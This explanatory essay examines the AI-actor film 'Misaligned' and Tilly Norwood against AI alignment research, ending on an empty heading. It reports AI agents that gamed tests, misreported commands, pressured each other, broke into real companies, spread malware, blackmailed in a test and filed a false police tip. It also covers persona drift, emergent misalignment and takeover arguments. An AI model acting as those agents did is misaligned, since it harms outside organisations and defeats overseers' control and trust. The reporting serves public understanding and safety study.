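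Under the narrow definition, she would still be misaligned, because the word describes a mismatch between a system and the people responsible for it, whichever side is right. A system that faithfully serves a dishonest company is aligned with that company. Jonker and Gomstyn describe a hiring tool that favours men because it learned from the records of a mostly male workforce. They call it misaligned with the value of gender equality, but it would be aligned with an employer who secretly preferred men.

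The broader definition, with human values as the standard, gives the more attractive answer about a truthful Tilly, but people disagree about values, and somebody has to decide whose count. Jonker and Gomstyn raise this question and point out that there is no universal moral code. They also cite the writer Brian Christian, who asks what happens if a system learns its values from what people have done rather than from who they want to be. Tilly has an extreme form of that problem because she has access to everyone's experience, which must include a great deal of cruelty and vanity. The synopsis includes no guidance on which parts she should copy.

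There is also a practical argument for the narrow definition. An AI system that breaks its limits whenever it judges them to be wrong is only as safe as its judgement, which people cannot reliably check in advance. Systems with excellent values and systems with terrible ones could both claim that their guardrails were unjust. Many researchers therefore want a system to object openly to a bad limit, or refuse to take part in something harmful, without secretly removing the limit. The argument weakens when the people in charge are dangerous, because obedience then protects them.

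### Which senses of the word fit

| Sense of "misaligned" | Does the synopsis fit? |
|---|---|
| The system abandons limits that its makers intended | Yes, assuming that her makers set the guardrails |
| It departs from its intended goals (Palmer's definition) | Unclear, because Tilly has no stated goals |
| Its makers rewarded the wrong thing (outer misalignment) | No sign of it |
| It learned a goal that its makers did not reward (inner misalignment) | Only if her desires existed before the bot arrived |
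| It cannot withstand manipulation | Yes, for those who count this as misalignment |
| Its actions have catastrophic unintended results (Ball's reading) | No catastrophe in the synopsis |
| It conflicts with human values | Unclear, because the synopsis describes no harm |

The title fits the film in the everyday sense that an AI stops keeping to the limits someone set for it. But Palmer's word "exactly" is too strong, because the trouble in the published plot begins with a stranger. Both classic forms of misalignment begin with the system's makers, who reward the wrong thing or fail to notice what it has learned.

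The studio's release advertises "existential AI chaos", a phrase that Stein quotes, which could mean a disaster of the kind Ball had in mind. But "existential" could refer either to threats to humanity's survival, as it does in discussions of AI risk, or to a young person wondering who she is, as is more natural in a coming-of-age story. The rest of the synopsis fits the second meaning better.

The plot fits the research meaning most oddly on human values. The synopsis treats becoming human and becoming misaligned as the same process, since Tilly grows "terrifyingly human" after she drops her guardrails. In research the two are unrelated. The boat in the lagoon was badly misaligned, but it was not human and would never feel ashamed. The same is true of the best-known imaginary example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's machine that turns the whole earth into paperclip factories because its makers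 told it to produce paperclips. Tilly comes to care that she was made out of other people's lives. On the broader definition, this moral concern could make her better aligned at the end of the synopsis than at the beginning.

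## How Tilly changes in the story and how real AI models come to misbehave

In *Misaligned*, a rogue bot talks Tilly out of her guardrails, which leads her to develop desires of her own, and these make her more human and more frightening. Researchers have seen something like each of these steps in real systems, though seldom in the film's order. New desires are the hardest to find evidence for, because most of the systems that caused trouble in 2026 were still working on a task someone had given them.

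### What guardrails consist of

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, writes text a piece at a time by calculating what is likely to come next. The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training.

Some guardrails are trained into a model's weights. After the model has learned to write, its developer rewards it for declining dangerous requests until it usually refuses them. Other guardrails are written instructions that the developer or a business customer places before every conversation, such as a rule that a bank's chatbot must not give tax advice. Filters are separate programs, often small AI models called classifiers, that check the messages going in and the answers coming out and can block either.

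Jacob Klein of Anthropic told the news site CyberScoop in November 2025 that users can talk any model out of its limits, which is why the company doesn't rely on refusals alone.

The synopsis treats guardrails as habits Tilly can drop once the bot convinces her. This is roughly right for trained refusals and written instructions. But a filter runs outside the model, so if her makers had installed one, it would keep blocking her answers even after the bot had persuaded her.

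Tilly's change also seems to last, which would be unusual for a real model. A conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so the next user gets the same model with the same refusals. The effect carries over only if the system keeps notes from earlier conversations or the developer uses those conversations for further training.

### Drifting out of character

A conversation can still move a model far from its usual character while it lasts. That character is normally a helpful assistant, but the model can produce many others because it learned from text by and about all sorts of people. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character.

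The researchers took three models that anyone can download, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, and had each answer 240 questions in 275 roles, including consultant, teenager, ghost and hive. As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these for each role and for the ordinary assistant, then subtracted the average of the roles from the assistant's average. The difference is a direction in the model's activations, which they named the assistant axis. Evaluators and consultants are near the assistant's end, while hermits, ghosts and actors are near the other.

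The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI system playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing. All three drifted away from it when the simulated user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature, even though the user wasn't trying to break their limits. In one case study, Meta's model drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

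This persona drift resembles the beginning of Tilly's story, and a long talk about what she is could plausibly be the first scene with the bot. But the drift was mostly a response to the user's latest message, which accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. The model's earlier position seemed to matter much less. If someone had interrupted the conversation to ask for a checklist, the model would probably have returned to its assistant persona.

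Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis. If *h* stands for the model's activations, *v* for the axis and τ for the minimum, the method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's current position. Suppose the minimum is 5 and *v* has a length of 1. A model at position 3 is 2 below the minimum, so the formula moves it 2 units towards the assistant. A model at position 6 stays where it is. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers to a set of hostile prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues had in effect built a guardrail that acts on the numbers from which the model produces its text, so it does not rely on the model to follow a rule.

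### Traits that pass through training

Further training changes a model's weights, so it is a better comparison for a lasting change like Tilly's. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that training can pass a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning.

In their best-known experiment, they instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They threw out any sequence that contained anything besides numbers and trained a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

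They repeated the experiment with a teacher model that earlier training had made hostile, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. The model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 per cent of open-ended questions. The original model gave none, and models trained on numbers from harmless teachers stayed below 1 per cent.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why. If two models start from the same weights and one takes a small enough training step to imitate the other's output, that step can't move it further from the other, whatever the output is about. For Tilly to pick up the bot's character this way, the two would have to start from nearly the same weights, and somebody would have to train her on text the bot had written, though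 the text wouldn't need to be seductive.

Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for code with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. When they asked the model eight selected questions on other topics, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. They named this spread of misaligned behaviour from narrow training "emergent misalignment".

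In a comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code the same but changed the users' requests to say that it was for a lesson on computer security. The hostile answers almost vanished. The original model appears to have learned what kind of assistant would secretly hand over bad code, and then answered other questions as that character.

This experiment also showed that losing guardrails and acquiring bad aims, which the synopsis joins, can happen separately. The model with the hostile opinions still refused most harmful requests. Another model, which the researchers had trained to accept harmful requests, seldom expressed such opinions. The bot would therefore have to both remove Tilly's guardrails and give her bad aims.

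### Where unwanted motives come from

A hostile answer does not by itself show that a model has a hostile desire. A model can write that AI should rule the world without doing anything to bring this about, so researchers also test what models do.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a test that put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The model could read that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In the main version of the test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs, though nobody had asked it to protect itself. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has since described other simulated cases in which a model defies a user's instructions for its own motives, such as protecting another model or steering a human coworker. These are the closest laboratory equivalents of Tilly's new wishes, though the researchers designed the situations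 to elicit such behaviour.

Anthropic believes the blackmail originated in internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company also reported that it had removed the behaviour from its newer models. If it is right about the cause, the model learned the behaviour from stories about machines like Tilly. That is also an outside influence, but it came through the training data, before any guardrails existed, and not from a single tempter.

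### The Hugging Face breach

In the week that Particle6 announced *Misaligned*, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running programs or opening web pages. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. It was running them through an internal test of hacking ability and described them as "hyperfocused" on finding the answers.

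The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters it uses for customers. These changes removed most of the agents' guardrails, so nobody had to talk the agents out of them.

OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the breach to four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Stuck agents left messages for each other in a shared software store, found a way onto the internet and searched for solutions there. About 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed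 in these messages were among the 198.

Much of the attack didn't even help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the right answers, but some had read online that the test also checks how an agent found its answer. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

The message board provided the closest real parallel to Tilly's bot. One agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and that pressure was enough for the first agent to carry on as if it had permission. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that the break-in was "clearly unethical". A few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

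Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group, which they called a "swarm". *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the breach for the research organisation METR. She found that 1,200 agents had communicated and 700 had worked together against Hugging Face. Agents pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks for the group, and several that volunteered ended their runs early. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

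This is the best evidence from the summer's incidents that a system had acquired a new goal, because an agent that gives up its own score to help a group is no longer simply doing its assignment. But the group's purpose developed from the test, and so did the access it collected. Training had also made this behavior more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced them.

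When OpenAI later ran the models on the same kind of task with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. These safeguards, which were missing earlier, restrained conduct that training had left in place. That is closer to a Tilly who had her desires before the bot arrived than to one who got them from the bot.

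### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, in a longer assessment published on 9 September.

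| Model | What it did while looking for the hidden text | Whether it recognised a real target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Yes, but it assumed that the test covered the company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public library, from which 15 real systems installed it | It repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence against this |
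| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually, and it then stopped |

Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in any of these cases. It blamed recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whichever way lets it continue. In July the company had attributed the attacks to honest confusion about what was real. It withdrew that explanation in September and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

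Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and affected real people and organisations. The closest parallel to the film's bot is in the institute's own description, which Moody quotes. An agent assigned to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network invented several people, used them to win a programmer's approval for harmful code, and sent messages meant to persuade strangers, or the strangers' AI coding tools, to run it. It also used Tor, software that people use to reach the dark web.

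The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, were much milder. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged the harm minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a separate case in which Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a Philadelphia police form and claimed that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

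The false tip gives little sign that the model had developed a new desire. The model had to produce an example task and the page contained a form, so it filled in the form. Most of the other cases are similar but larger in scale, with a system that had an assignment, met an obstacle and went around it. Axios concluded something similar in July about both companies' models, which appeared to be trying to finish their tests rather than pursue independent goals.

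That conclusion rests partly on the companies' accounts of their own products and on reasoning text that Anthropic now treats as imperfect evidence. It also fits the Hugging Face swarm less well than the other cases. But none of these systems sought fame or tried to find out who it was. In the synopsis, Tilly gets into trouble by developing ambitions nobody gave her, whereas a real agent with her job would be more likely to cause trouble by pursuing followers too hard.

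### The dispute over "rogue"

News outlets quickly settled on the word "rogue" for these events. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, the trade publication Capacity reported in *OpenAI AI model “lies and cheats” during test to exploit Hugging Face* (2026) that the model "went rogue". The film's publicity had used the same word for its bot two weeks earlier.

In September, Moody, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, called talk of rogue agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. He rejects the word "rogue" in his headline, but he takes the incidents seriously and describes researchers as increasingly concerned.

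Calling a model "rogue" in a headline blames the machine and can hide the decisions of the people managing it. OpenAI chose to run the test with weakened safeguards, and one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders who handled the first security alert in July didn't know what those messages meant. Axios had to correct a related mistake in its story about Anthropic. The company's models had not "escaped" from anything, because their internet connection was already open.

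Human terms are hard to avoid entirely. In the same article, Moody described how agents pressed each other to make sacrifices, then conceded that it was hard to see what other words would work. The companies have trouble avoiding them too. Fortune reports that Anthropic calls most of the conduct in its October report "persistence". That word is no less anthropomorphic than "rogue", and it makes getting around a restriction sound like diligence.

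Researchers also use "rogue" in a narrower sense. Cotra warned that AI agents might soon be able to maintain a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, meaning copies of a model running without the company's safety measures. "Rogue" here describes how the system is running and who controls it, not its feelings. Similarly, in the older expression "rogue trader", the trader takes risks the bank has forbidden, often while trying to make money for the bank. An agent that breaks into another company to pass its employer's test is doing much the same thing.

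Moody's objection is strongest against headlines that suggest a machine has rebelled. It is weaker against calling a system "rogue" when it acts outside its authority, since people need a short word for that and "unauthorised" doesn't convey the scale of what happened in July. The film's bot is rogue in the sense those headlines suggest, since the synopsis never mentions what anyone had authorised it to do.

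### Becoming human and becoming dangerous

In the synopsis, Tilly becomes more frightening as she becomes more human. In one of the best-known arguments about AI risk, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares instead fear machines whose motives are not human enough.

In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) sets out their argument in steps. Current training methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn high scores in training. The world that best satisfies those drives will be one that people would find worthless. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, could take over and create that world. Building superintelligence with these methods would therefore end in disaster.

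Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who gave the talk in a personal capacity, doubts the first step because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes human ideas of good and bad available to shape their motives. Evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as a comparison, had no such material. Early animals could not adopt passing on their genes as a goal because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith also points out that researchers have found features inside models that people can understand, and that developers have had little trouble producing reasonably human assistants.

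He also thinks the argument fails logically. In the essay on which he based the talk, he argues that an AI system with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. The book's second step concerns a system's favourite outcome, which is dangerous only if the system would seize power to get it. Many people would arrange the world very oddly if they could, but wouldn't rob a bank to pay for it. On this view, safety depends more on what a system will refuse to do than on how closely its tastes resemble ours.

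Defenders of the book can reasonably reply that a model can learn to play a pleasant person without having a pleasant person's motives, as a sober actor can play a drunk. Good conduct in ordinary conversations is also limited evidence of how a system with far more power would behave. The agents in the Hugging Face breach also came from a company that trains its models to be helpful and harmless, yet some of them set aside their scruples when another agent posted a two-letter message. The reliable refusals Carlsmith discusses would have to survive much harder tests than that message.

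One can also object from the film's side that a machine can learn people's worse traits from their writing. The blackmail in Anthropic's test and the pressure that agents put on each other in July were all too human. A system with fewer human traits, and without ambition or fear of being switched off, might be easier to live with.

The same conduct can look human to one observer and alien to another. In February 2023 an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and wanted to be alive. Carlsmith saw an "alien AI energy" in Sydney, while a screenwriter might see an early version of Tilly. Carlsmith also complains that people who took Sydney as strong evidence of danger have not given equal weight to the many later chatbots that behaved well.

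Research on the assistant axis by Lu and colleagues gives some support to the synopsis. When they pushed models away from the assistant's end of the axis, Alibaba's model began to claim a human past. Asked where it came from while playing an economist, it normally named its developer, but after the push it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Models far from the assistant's end were also more likely to answer harmful questions, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so a model that begins to claim a human past may well need monitoring.

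But Google's model usually gave itself an invented machine-like identity rather than a human one, and under a stronger push both it and Meta's became mystical and theatrical. The safe end of the axis has human origins too. When the researchers pushed models that had not yet learned to be assistants towards that end, the models wrote in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The harm also depended on the role, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant. How dangerous Tilly becomes would likewise depend largely on whom she resembles.

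## What the real Tilly Norwood is made of

In the story, Tilly has a single mind that the bot can win over. The real Norwood is a look, a name and a written personality that Particle6 applies to several pieces of software. The chatbot that gives interviews is separate from the tools that generate Norwood's film scenes, which do not hold conversations. If someone talked the chatbot out of its guardrails, Norwood would look and behave the same on screen.

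### The three modes

According to *Scene Stealer*, Brodesser-Akner's (2026) profile of Norwood for the New York Times Magazine, Particle6 can generate a scene from a written prompt, have a human performer drive Norwood as a "digital twin", or run a live version that talks to people.

To generate a scene, a director types a description, such as Norwood looking back in terror during a chase, and software generates the picture, movement and voice. Most video generators start from random visual noise and refine it step by step until it fits the description. The noise is different each time, so the same prompt produces different versions, and a person has to choose between them. When Brodesser-Akner asked for a break-up scene, she had four versions within four seconds. She judged most of them passable but none great. The earliest tests of Norwood were worse. Van der Velden showed CBS News some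 tests of different emotions and admitted the acting was "not up to my standards at all".

Norwood's face came from the same process of generating and choosing. Van der Velden began by telling ChatGPT that the two of them would make the most famous actress, and asked for symmetrical features, clear skin and green eyes. Some of the pictures looked like anime or a video game character, and others showed a figure with three legs or six fingers on one hand. According to Brodesser-Akner, the team found that simple prompts worked best. The last request, in March 2025, was for freckles.

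With a digital twin, motion capture records a performer's movements and expressions, and software transfers them to a figure with a different face. Van der Velden performs Norwood but does not look like the character. She would like other actors to license twins of themselves, which could play them as children or do nude scenes in their place.

In the live version, according to Brodesser-Akner, ChatGPT supplies the replies, ElevenLabs supplies the voice, and Tavus, which makes talking video characters, combines them into something like a person on a video call. Brodesser-Akner noticed that there was a long pause before the answers and that Norwood's head briefly swelled after each question.

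The live version can also use the computer's camera. Edwards reports that it apparently recognised the Web Summit logo behind him and worked out where he was. The personality is a 15-page prompt, which van der Velden told him works equally well with any of the major language models. She could therefore replace the model that generates Norwood's words, and callers might not notice.

### Keeping one character for 90 minutes

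Particle6 has not disclosed which tools it is using for *Misaligned*. Its 2025 sketch used ten, and its March 2026 music video used Suno, a music generator, for the vocals. IBM thinks the challenge will be making Norwood seem like the same character in every scene, since different systems may generate different parts of the performance.

Keeping Norwood's face consistent is much harder over the length of a feature. If each generated shot lasts five seconds, a 90-minute film needs 1,080 shots. If the software gets her face right 99 per cent of the time, it will still be slightly wrong in about eleven of them. Choosing from four versions of every shot means watching six hours of material, which is not much for a film editor, but fifty versions would mean watching 75 hours.

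Michigan Public (2025) reported that Norwood's early social media clips were all monologues to the camera, which left it unclear whether the character could play a scene with other actors. Showing the bot persuade Tilly will presumably require at least one long scene between the two, in which both faces must look consistent and react to each other at the right moment.

Lottie Webb, the Particle6 producer, told Northeastern University that specialists combine publicly available AI tools with custom workflows to keep the character emotionally consistent. She did not describe the workflows, but the way the illustrations for Brodesser-Akner's profile were made gives some idea of how the studio works. The magazine repeatedly prompted ChatGPT for images of a young woman in a pose that specified even the position of her right hand. Particle6 then adjusted the results to look like Norwood.

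The studio relies on other companies' tools, which their owners can change or withdraw during a production that should take about a year. IBM expects the studio to need a reliable record of which model generated each shot. If an editor notices late in the process that a face looks wrong, they could use the record to find the model that made the neighbouring shots and return to it, if its owner still offers it.

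### Motion capture or no human in the picture

IBM says the film will likely mix fully generated scenes with a motion-captured twin. That conflicts with Jason Donati's account to Northeastern University, in which he described a method that uses no human performer and no motion capture. Neither account comes from someone working on the film, and IBM's writer seems to have drawn on the magazine profile.

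Software can generate a frame from a performer's recorded movements as well as from a written prompt, so Webb's statement that software generates every frame does not show whether a performer was involved.

The other evidence leans towards IBM's account. Besides the wire story's mention of human actors, the credits of the March music video included an actor, and the studio plans to use performers' expressions and timing in *Storm Dogs*. It would have good reason to do the same in a comedy, where timing matters so much. Donati could still be right, since Particle6 also wants to show what AI can do, and a performance made without an actor would show that more strikingly. The studio has not publicly said which account is correct.

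### Whether Norwood could be misaligned

Brodesser-Akner raised this possibility five weeks before Particle6 announced the film. She described misalignment as an AI misinterpreting a prompt, and joked that a misaligned Norwood, told to become the best actress in the world, might murder Meryl Streep. She said she did not know how seriously to take the concern.

Her joke resembles the story of King Midas, but it depends on a system that can make plans and act on them. A video generator given the same instruction would probably produce a few seconds of a woman holding an award, and the live version would comment on Meryl Streep. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were dangerous because they could run programs and keep trying for days.

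A video generator that a director controls shot by shot has very little opportunity to pursue a goal. It turns a description into a clip and stops, and it cannot influence what the director asks for next. A clip that shows Norwood with three legs is an error, not evidence that the generator is pursuing a goal.

The sexualised pictures are a better candidate for misalignment. Brodesser-Akner writes that most of the early Norwoods were too pornographic, and she suspects that the software had learned from pornography. One of van der Velden's own prompts had asked for a semitransparent dress, so the software was not the only cause. Still, a consistent bias away from what the makers wanted would count as misalignment under IBM's broad definition, like that of the hiring tool that favoured men. The bias is not a goal in the researchers' sense, because an image generator does not try other ways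 to produce sexualised pictures after someone rewrites the prompt.

With the digital twin, a person decides how Norwood behaves. If van der Velden plays a scene angrily, she chose the anger, though a badly copied frown would be a malfunction. The more realistic danger is misuse. Brodesser-Akner mentions the objection that someone could change an actor's performance in postproduction without permission.

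The live version composes its own replies to strangers, and nobody approves them first. At Web Summit it complimented van der Velden on her hair. Van der Velden told Edwards that her team had not coded Norwood to always be nice to her. They had written a warm and engaging personality, and the model produced the compliment from the context.

The same is true of the small lies that van der Velden attributes to the prompt. The model decides during a conversation what to lie about and which lies count as small. The same line in the prompt might produce both a false story about a day on set, which would do little harm, and a false answer about whether Norwood was recording the call, which could matter a great deal.

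Her explanation is plausible and easy to test. The studio could delete the passage about lying, ask the chatbot the same questions several hundred times, and count the false answers. If they almost disappeared, the prompt was the cause. The studio could also run the full prompt on models from two companies. If only one model gave false answers, that model would be at least partly the cause. Particle6 does not appear to have published such a test.

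Particle6 wrote a prompt but, as far as is known, did not train the language model that runs Norwood. If a badly chosen score or a badly learned goal causes something Norwood says, the fault probably arose at OpenAI or whichever company trained the model. A prompt can still bring out such faults. Interviewers tend to ask Norwood about its nature, and questions of this kind led to persona drift in the research on the assistant axis. The researchers did not test Norwood or ChatGPT. In separate safety tests, chatbots on popular character platforms gave unsafe answers considerably more often than ordinary language models did.

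Some of Norwood's odd behaviour needs no such explanation. During an interview with the broadcaster Piers Morgan, the live version began to speak Cantonese for no apparent purpose, which looks like a malfunction. CBS News' *Why my interview with AI actor Tilly Norwood creeped me out* (2026) describes a more unsettling case, in which Norwood could tell the reporter's exact age and the part of the United States she came from within a minute, and it was not clear how. A camera image and an accent would allow a good guess at both, but other explanations are possible.

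### Safeguards for callers

For a time the public could call Norwood too. The character's website links to a safety page, a privacy policy and "Terms of Use & Payment Terms", which suggests that some callers had to pay. The best-known safeguard was an age check. In *Vous voulez parler à cette actrice IA ?*, an article for the French technology site Clubic, Loupia (2026) reported that Xicoia required callers worldwide to scan their faces before a video call, and that its system then analysed their emotions throughout the conversation.

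The age check could keep children away from the chatbot, but it would not affect what Norwood said to adults. The emotion analysis could help callers if Xicoia used it to detect distress and then end the conversation or suggest where to find help. But if Xicoia used it to reward replies that kept people excited and talking, it would repeat the studio's mistake in the Juno example. There is no sign that Xicoia did this.

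According to Loupia, the company was due to close the service for good on 27 September 2026. Edwards spoke to Norwood in November on van der Velden's own laptop, so the live version still existed. The chatbot now has fewer chances to do harm because it has fewer callers and its creator often sits beside it. As far as the published accounts show, it can only see, listen and talk, which makes it far less dangerous than an agent that can run programs or spend money.

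### The dispute over training data

The shame that Tilly develops in the film concerns the human work from which AI models learn, and whether the people who made that work agreed to this use. Alignment is a separate matter, because whether a company had the right to use its training films does not determine whether the resulting system is obedient or dangerous.

In September 2025, SAG-AFTRA said that Norwood was not an actor but a character generated by a computer program trained on the work of countless professional performers, "without permission or compensation". Pierrepont (2026) reports in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the union's president, Sean Astin, has argued that such characters consist of material that does not belong to them. Astin wants people to be credited and paid when AI companies use their work.

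Nobody outside the companies that built Norwood's tools can check the charge in full, because those companies have not published complete lists of their training data. Some evidence does support it. OpenAI told a committee of the British House of Lords that it would be impossible to train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Brodesser-Akner also reports that many early versions of Norwood looked like Kim Kardashian, although nobody asks for Kardashian in the prompts she quotes. A program can produce a particular celebrity's face only if it has learned something about that face, most likely from photographs.

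The union is therefore probably right that performers' work went into Norwood and that most of them gave no permission. That complaint would stand even if Norwood resembled nobody, but it does not show that the studio copied any one person. Briony Monroe, a Scottish actress, has alleged that Norwood copies her likeness and mannerisms, and said she was consulting Equity, the British actors' union. She would need evidence about her in particular, such as a prompt containing her name or her photograph.

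Payment would be difficult to arrange. If a film earned £10 million and its producers set aside 5 per cent for the 100,000 performers whose work had trained the software, each would receive £5. Few actors would consider that fair payment for helping to build a competitor, so the right to refuse may matter more to them than the fee.

Pierrepont reports that the union warned producers who have signed its contracts that they must give notice and bargain if they use a synthetic performer. That could affect an American studio that wanted to work with Norwood, but it would not compensate anyone for past training.

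### Van der Velden's reply

Van der Velden replied on Instagram that same September that Norwood was a creative work and replaced no one. K-LOVE, an American radio network, quoted her as calling the character "a piece of art". She later told The Ankler, an entertainment newsletter, that people had been misinformed and thought Norwood would take their jobs, and that she would be terrified too in that case. She places Norwood in an "AI genre" separate from animation and traditional film and television.

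Brodesser-Akner reports that the studio's rules, "for now", allow Norwood to be used only for experiments or to play an AI character in a standard production. The casting in *Misaligned* is consistent with these rules, since Tilly is an AI character. For the same reason, no human actress has obviously lost the part, although human actors have often played machines.

But her promise about jobs is weaker than it sounds, because AI actors could keep newcomers from building careers even if Norwood never takes a specific role from them. IBC reported that when van der Velden launched Xicoia, she predicted that the next cultural icons would be synthetic, "stars that never tire, never age". A separate genre would still compete with other films for money and viewers. Richard Lachman, who teaches digital media at Toronto Metropolitan University, told CBC News that AI actors who live forever would reduce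 the opportunities for new ones. He also worries that AI could most easily take over the small independent productions where actors learn their craft.

Her reply also does not address the question of training data. A collage can be an original work of art and still contain photographs that the artist had no right to use. In a later statement, the union accepted that people put effort into making Norwood, but said the process undermines the conditions that make storytelling possible.

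Van der Velden also says in her defence that she did not invent the technology and used tools available to anyone with a credit card. This is a fair point about blame, since the companies that trained the models chose the data. It is a less convincing excuse for the studio, because Particle6 chose the tools, and some companies sell video generators that they say they trained only on licensed footage. The digital twin avoids part of the problem, because Van der Velden agreed to perform as Norwood, and another actor could do the same for a fee. But the character's face would still come from image software with the same disputed history.

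### Whether Tilly's shame answers the complaint

Norwood's public remarks about feelings have been inconsistent. In 2025 a post on the character's Facebook page claimed "very real emotions", according to *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*, an article listed by the University of Melbourne. In November 2026 the chatbot told Edwards that guilt was a very human feeling and that it was not sure it had "the hardware for it". Neither remark is evidence of an inner life. The film would give Tilly a feeling very close to the guilt that the chatbot was not sure it could have.

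Writing the union's complaint into the plot is a partial concession, because a heroine ashamed of what she is made from would make little sense if the complaint were baseless. The studio came close to the same concession in its March music video, in which Norwood sings that it "didn't come from nowhere". A comedy could also bring the question of consent to people who would never read a union's statement.

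The concession is vague, though. The union referred to professional performers, who have contracts, names and a claim to payment. The synopsis refers to "the whole of humanity", and a debt to everybody is easy to acknowledge because no particular person can claim payment. The shame also falls on the wrong party, since Tilly did not choose her training data. Her makers do not settle the union's complaint by writing a film in which she feels ashamed.

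Particle6 also often makes use of criticism. Van der Velden fed her published defence of Norwood into ChatGPT to produce the song for the music video. When Brodesser-Akner visited London, van der Velden had hired comedy writers to develop a "dramatic comedy" about the world's hatred of the character, which may have been an early form of *Misaligned*. Particle6 sells Tilly and Anti-Tilly T-shirts on Norwood's website for £15 each, so it can earn money from its critics without doing what they ask.

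A real answer would be for Particle6 to name the tools behind the film, choose ones with licensed training data where they exist, and pay performers whose work it can identify. The website's call for rules on consent and credit has similar aims, but the studio could do much of this without waiting for a law.

The scene in which Tilly first feels ashamed will be a practical test. The filmmaker Jeff Most told Pierrepont that screen acting "lives in the eyes", in emotions an actor conveys with a glance. If software generates that glance from a prompt, it will rely on patterns from recordings of real people, many of them probably actors who never agreed to help. If a performer supplies it through motion capture, the studio can at least ask that person's permission, pay them and credit them.

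## How the publicity uses the language of AI safety

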